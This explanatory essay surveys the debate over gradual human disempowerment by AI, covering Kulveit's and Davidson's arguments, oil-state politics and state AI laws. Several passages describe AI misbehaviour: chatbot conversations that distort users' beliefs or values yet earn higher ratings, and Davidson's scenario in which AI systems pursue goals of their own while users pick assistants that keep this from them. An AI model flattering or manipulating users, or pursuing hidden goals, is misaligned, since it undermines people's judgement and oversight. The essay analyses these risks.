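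American states have done more than the federal government to make safety policies compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These laws make it harder to abandon a safeguard quietly, but they largely leave developers to write their own frameworks, so a company can still weaken its policy publicly. The penalties are also small compared with what developers stand to gain. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

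No American law can remove a developer's worry about its Chinese rivals. This worry is one of the main objections to slowing down, and Axios reports that Chinese models were catching up with American ones. After a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. So far the talks have put no limit on either country's developers.

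A channel for communicating about incidents may still be worth having. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They signed their first limits on missile launchers nine years later, whereas the three racing laboratories in Gan's example need only 18 months.

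## Whether many small handovers to AI could leave humans without power

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its operator asked. This gradual disempowerment differs from a safety race, which ends in disaster when somebody releases a system that goes wrong.

### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions by voting and shopping, but also because institutions need their labour, taxes and obedience. If AI removes that need, votes and purchases may count for less too, because withholding labour, taxes or obedience would no longer put pressure on institutions.

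A firm that needs skilled staff has to treat them well enough to keep them. Once AI does the work more cheaply, competition pushes firms to use it, and then to let it make decisions, because having a manager approve every loan slows the company down. As wages' share of income falls, firms also have less reason to make what wage earners want.

Ideas and customs have always needed human minds to spread, and a belief that left its followers poor or dead tended to disappear. AI can write articles, make films and keep people company, so a harmful belief could keep spreading without healthy, productive followers. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson rejects much of the argument but agrees with this point.

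A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and all of them can refuse to cooperate. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds joined the protesters instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies and policed the streets with machines would not run that risk.

These losses reinforce one another because companies can spend their gains on lobbying, a government with less to fear from voters does not restrain them, and AI-made media get people used to the result.

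Parts of this argument are older. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that society might get steadily better at improving whatever it can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, while losing its ability to get what it actually wants, such as safety. In 2021 Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another, grow quickly and eventually use up resources people need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues add an account of what kept institutions serving people's interests.

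History fits that account only loosely. American cotton planters depended completely on enslaved workers, who had no political power at all, so being needed doesn't help people who can't refuse. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, suggested to the interviewer Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy may be a brief episode, which probably not by coincidence began around the Industrial Revolution. But India gave all adults the vote in 1950, when most of them were illiterate and worked on the land. (Indians had won independence partly by refusing to cooperate with British rule, which does fit the account.)

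Pensioners are a harder case. A reader of one of Jan Kulveit's later posts asked why modern economies support so many people who do not contribute to them. Part of the answer is that pensioners vote and their children work. The treatment of pensioners shows that a state can be generous to people it doesn't need, but it doesn't show how a state would treat its citizens if it needed none of them.

### Brakes that weaken as people lose influence

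Past recoveries from weak demand are less reassuring about gradual disempowerment, because it would weaken the people who are supposed to slow it down. A slump leaves the central bank's powers and workers' votes intact. In those recoveries, employers also needed workers again once demand returned.

An invented example shows how much difference this makes. People's influence today has a score of 100. In every round, competition takes away 10 points, and people win back a quarter of the points they were missing when the round began. Their score settles at 60, where they are missing 40 points and so win back 10 each round, the same number they lose.

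Now suppose that people's ability to fight back shrinks along with their influence. If h is their score at the start of a round, then:

points won back = 0.25 × (100 − h) × (h ÷ 100)

This is never more than 6.25, which it reaches when h is 50. If competition takes 10 points a round, nothing stops the decline.

| Score after | Constant brake, 10 points lost per round | Weakening brake, 10 points lost per round | Weakening brake, 5 points lost per round |
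|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rounds | 77 | 76 | 88 |
| 10 rounds | 62 | 46 | 78 |
| 15 rounds | 61 | 25 | 75 |
| In the end | 60 | 0 | 72 |

After three rounds, the two cases with 10 points of pressure look almost the same. With a weakening brake, the net loss per round shrinks from 10 points in the first round to fewer than 4 in the tenth, so an observer would have good reason to think resistance was working. Then the losses grow again, and the score reaches zero in the nineteenth round.

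When competition takes only 5 points a round, even a weakening brake holds unless a shock pushes the score below about 28. So the outcome depends on how strong the pressure is compared with the resistance, as well as on whether AI weakens its own brakes. Nobody has measured the pressure or the resistance.

Jedlička expects resistance to start early. People respond to what they believe AI will do to them, much as depositors withdraw their money from a bank they believe is failing, so they may mobilise before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls a sudden upheaval caused by the expectation of very powerful AI a "social singularity". In the example, people would then fight back while their score was still close to 100. This is a serious objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but Jedlička supports it mainly with historical analogies. An upheaval could also end with somebody seizing power.

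### Passing the burden from one institution to the next

The most common reply is that people keep their legal powers. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points out that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs.

In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit responds that such replies keep shifting the problem from one institution to another. Economists expect the state to redistribute income. When someone asks why a state that no longer needs its citizens would do so, people point to democratic culture, and when someone asks what protects that culture, they point back to the economy or the state. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but a falling need for people would weaken all three institutions at once.

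If Kulveit is right, optimists commit a fallacy of composition when they infer that all institutions can be rescued at once because any one that fails can be rescued by the others. Davidson replies that institutions that can drag one another down can also hold one another up, and since they work tolerably well now, they might be expected to keep one another that way. Kulveit and colleagues need the pressure from AI to be strong enough to overcome this support, but they describe that pressure without estimating its size.

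They may also overestimate how well institutions serve people today. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* objects that their framework depends on institutions already being aligned well enough with people's interests for corrections to work. If they are not, corrections are already less effective than the argument assumes, but people also have less influence to lose.

### Owning the machines

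Davidson's main economic objection is that people will still own capital. If machines do all the work, wages disappear and all income goes to these owners. An owner can let an AI system invest the money without supervision and still keep the profit, so competition gives nobody a reason to let AI systems own capital.

Kulveit replies that it is hard to know what to own while technology is transforming the economy, and that property rights are only as reliable as the state that enforces them. Another participant in the discussion of Davidson's post adds that wages also act as insurance, since a worker whose savings are stolen can go on working, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

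For AI to end up with most of the wealth, some of it would have to pass out of human ownership. Suppose, with invented figures, that organisations run by AI for nobody's benefit hold 1 per cent of all capital, and that all capital earns 10 per cent a year. The organisations reinvest everything, so their capital grows by 10 per cent a year, while people spend half of their returns, so theirs grows by 5 per cent. The organisations would own half of all capital after about 99 years. If the government taxed away half of their income, their capital would grow only as fast as people's, and their share would stay at 1 per cent.

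Ownership is therefore a better protection than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, as long as the state enforces it and taxes those who escape it. But it protects only people who own something. Most people have little capital compared with what they earn from work, so Davidson expects wealth to become highly concentrated.

A legal title can also outlast the power it once gave. Kulveit's example is the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it. A critic in the same discussion objects that kings lost their power through conflict, not through gradual, peaceful change. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, James II fled in 1688, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. The monarchy is still a good example of ownership in name only, but it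 is a poor example of losing power without anyone noticing.

Davidson and Kulveit have a similar dispute about whether wealth gives people control over culture. Davidson thinks that if people have most of the wealth, they will decide what kind of culture AI produces, and that they will copy whoever is visibly flourishing. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want to buy. He notes that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have hardly any money influence what Elon Musk thinks.

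*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for cases in which the chatbot risked distorting users' beliefs, replacing their own values or leading them to act against those values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they became more common over time, and users gave higher ratings to conversations with a greater risk of this kind. These findings give some support to the worry that markets will supply products that weaken people, though one chatbot's conversations can't show that a whole culture is turning against its members.

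### What oil money does to governments

Much of the reassurance so far depends on the state, so it matters how governments behave when they don't need their citizens' taxes. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives largely on income from natural resources. The political version of the "resource curse" is the claim that this income makes governments less democratic.

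*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the units of text that AI systems process, compares a government funded by AI to those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It says most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly well but can't vote out their rulers. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment.

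The best-known early test is Ross (2001), *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, in the Middle East and elsewhere. He estimated that depending on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He found at least tentative support for three explanations: governments with oil money can tax lightly and buy support, they can spend more on repression, and their people are slower to move into the kinds of work and education that encourage demands for democracy.

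Haber and Menaldo (2009), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected to the method because countries with oil differ from countries without it in many ways that no dataset records, such as how they were colonised. Any of these differences might explain why they are less democratic. They therefore compared each country with its own past, using data going back to 1800, and found that countries did not become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources. In the 2011 published version, many of the tests even suggested that resources help democracy a little.

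Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and models but analyzed different periods separately. They accept that there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but find a pronounced one since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until governments in developing countries took control of it in the 1970s. Oil then began to hinder transitions to democracy.

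This accounts for both earlier results, which is a good reason to believe it. A prediction made in advance would be somewhat stronger evidence, since a researcher who already knows the overall result can look for a period in which it fails. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a wider review, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

That finding doesn't fully support the argument about AI, because it concerns dictatorships that survive, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that democracies will stop serving their citizens. Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped make them rich, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

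*Crude Democracy*, a book by the political scientist Thad Dunning, argues that resource wealth can encourage democracy as well as autocracy. Rich families have less reason to fear majority rule if the government can pay for schools and hospitals with oil revenue instead of taxing them. This effect is unlikely to carry over to AI, because the profits would go first to private owners. To spend those profits on everybody else, a government would have to tax the owners, who might then oppose elections.

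### How far AI profits resemble oil

If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger depends on who receives the money. The most popular remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would help citizens, but it would also make the government depend on revenue that doesn't come from their work. *Position* recommends passing such a tax early, before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens. That may help, but a later government could still keep the money unless people also had secure rights to it.

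Norway is the usual example of how to manage oil wealth. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) describes it as a democracy that puts its oil profits into a public investment fund, which plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and its government still relies on millions of people who work and pay taxes. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays that applies the rentier comparison to AI, doubts that comparing Norway with Congo is very informative, because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

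AI could be worse than oil in some respects. An oil state needs people to staff its army, police and ministries, and a ruler who loses their loyalty can fall. If machines did these jobs, the ruler wouldn't need that loyalty. Citizens of an oil state can also start businesses and learn trades, but AI that could do nearly everything would compete with them in that work too.

AI could be better than oil in other respects. A government can seize an oil field and run it for decades with foreign help, but AI companies are harder to seize and keep running because they depend on research, chips and customers in several countries. The countries that lead in AI also include old democracies, whose courts and parties predate the wealth from AI. The Gulf states may eventually provide a more direct test. Soliman (2026), in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, writes that they are investing heavily in AI because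 oil is already starting to bring them less revenue and influence.

### Good advice, and who gets it

Some alignment researchers think future AI systems will solve the problem. An aligned system, one that does what the people in charge of it intend, could warn them that they were losing control and help them coordinate. Davidson adds that handing decisions to such a system could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing might be a grave mistake.

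Kulveit asks whose intentions the system would serve. Most people will not have a powerful AI they built themselves, because companies and governments build the best ones. If a government's systems serve the state as an institution, its officials may end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become something like a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects citizens and officials to fight that.

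*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a simulation to show how helping one person can harm another. An AI assistant works for a single user in a small grid world that also contains a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly and worked out its user's goal in order to pursue it, the bystander lost power in 96 per cent of the generated settings. When it tried to keep its user's options open instead, the figure was 27 per cent. More capable assistants did not always do more harm. The results are weak evidence of how often this would happen among real people, but they refute the idea that AI must be safe for everybody if each system serves its own user well.

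A person with a faithful adviser may still not want to hear the truth. The researcher Steve Byrnes suggests a "law of conservation of wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences will not make them wise. Someone who prefers not to question a cherished belief may get an assistant that never questions it. Political leaders already appoint bad advisers even when good ones are available.

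Good advice can create a different problem if people come to depend on it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) measures a person's disempowerment by their original goals:

disempowerment = what they could have secured at the start without an adviser − what they can expect now

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone could have secured 100 alone and gets 120 by following an adviser. Their disempowerment is −20, a gain. But under certain assumptions, the model implies that as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less by ignoring it. If that amount falls to 70 and the company behind the adviser changes the adviser so that the person gets only 80, disempowerment rises to 20. The person will still keep the adviser, because leaving would get them only 70. So a capable adviser can make people better off while also making them easier to exploit.

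### Power for a few instead of power for nobody

Several critics accept that most people could lose their influence but doubt that everyone would. In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one critic asks how shareholders would lose the ability to spend their own money, and why no politician could win an election by promising to stop building golden statues for AI while people starved.

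Davidson thinks a small number of people in governments and AI companies would control the most important systems. They could ask truthful AI what was about to happen to them, and because they would deal with one another repeatedly, they could punish anyone who broke an agreement to hold back. He guesses that if developers solve alignment, a future in which all humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. His estimate is rough, but he asks a good question about how the last few powerful people would lose control.

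Kulveit replies that people at the top of large organisations have less freedom than they seem to. A chief executive who ignores what the company needs to stay competitive will soon be replaced, so the person nominally in charge often serves the organisation. Another participant suggests that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then their AI takes over. Neither reply explains why owners who could still change their systems' goals would leave them unchanged until they had lost everything.

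Davidson also tries to make the best case for the other side. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their models. Systems that sometimes pursue worthless goals of their own are slightly more profitable than those that don't. People who use them come to believe that this behavior is harmless, or even that AI deserves its share of the world's resources, and they choose assistants that don't tell them otherwise. Sensible people who hold back become a shrinking minority. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but it requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for many years without anyone correcting it.

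Kulveit and colleagues make a stronger case that ordinary people could lose their influence than that all humans could. Either outcome would be terrible for most people, but if a small group of people still ruled, they could change course, and they could easily keep everybody alive if they wanted to.

The two dangers also call for partly opposite remedies. Spreading control of AI among many companies and countries makes it harder for a few people to take over, but it increases the competition that pushes each of them to hand over more decisions to AI. A single authority could end that competition, but it would be the concentration of power that critics fear. A policy that helps with both dangers has to give many people control without making them compete in this way, for example by giving citizens shares in AI companies and a say in common rules.

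### Would anyone notice in time?

Davidson sees little reason to work on the problem now because a gradual loss of power, unlike a sudden coup, leaves time to respond. People can study it as it happens, and by then they will have powerful AI to help them. This is reasonable if the loss is visible and resistance doesn't weaken. But in the invented example where resistance weakens, the decline looked least alarming around the tenth round, when people had already lost more than half of their influence.

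Influence is hard to measure. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that figures on how widely people use AI do not distinguish uses that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. A company whose programmers let AI write all their code may have given up control, or it may just be getting more done.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose looking at which groups can settle a decision. In a committee of five people who approve loans by majority vote, any three can decide. If two of them are replaced by AI systems that always vote together, the systems need only one person's support, while the three remaining people must be unanimous to outvote them. Replacing a third person with a system of the same kind looks like no bigger a step than the first two replacements, but it lets the systems decide every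 loan, however the other two people vote.

People can also lose control while still holding every position. If an AI system selects three applicants out of a thousand and a committee chooses among those three, the system has made most of the decision. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government and the military, and regular checks on whether an organisation could still return decisions to people. The checks are more useful, because a person who only signs what a machine has prepared would still count towards the minimum.

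Noticing the problem would not solve it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who finds the argument convincing, says in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he knows of no good solution and that all the known options seem horrible.

### What would count against the argument

Data support some links in the argument, while others rest on analogies or invented scenarios. Each link implies something people could observe.

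| Link | What supports it now | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hand work and decisions to AI | Weaker hiring of young people in some exposed jobs; little evidence yet about decisions | Firms that keep people in charge hold their own against rivals that do not |
| States that don't need citizens' taxes serve them less | Oil states since about 1980, mainly dictatorships | A government that lives on AI revenue loses an election and leaves office |
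| AI turns culture against people's interests | Users' approval of some chatbot conversations that risk weakening their judgement | People regularly choose assistants that challenge them over ones that flatter them |
| A loss in one institution disables the others | Examples of lobbying and analogies with past politics | Voters who have lost their jobs win higher taxes on AI companies against those companies' opposition |
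| Even owners and rulers lose control | Analogies with kings and large organisations | Owners overrule their AI systems at little cost, long after handing over daily decisions |

The fourth row matters most because it contains the claim that AI disables the brakes. A victory for voters while companies still need most of them as workers would prove little, since democracies have worked that way for a century. It would be much stronger evidence against the claim if people whose work had not been needed for years could still make a government act against the companies that fund it.
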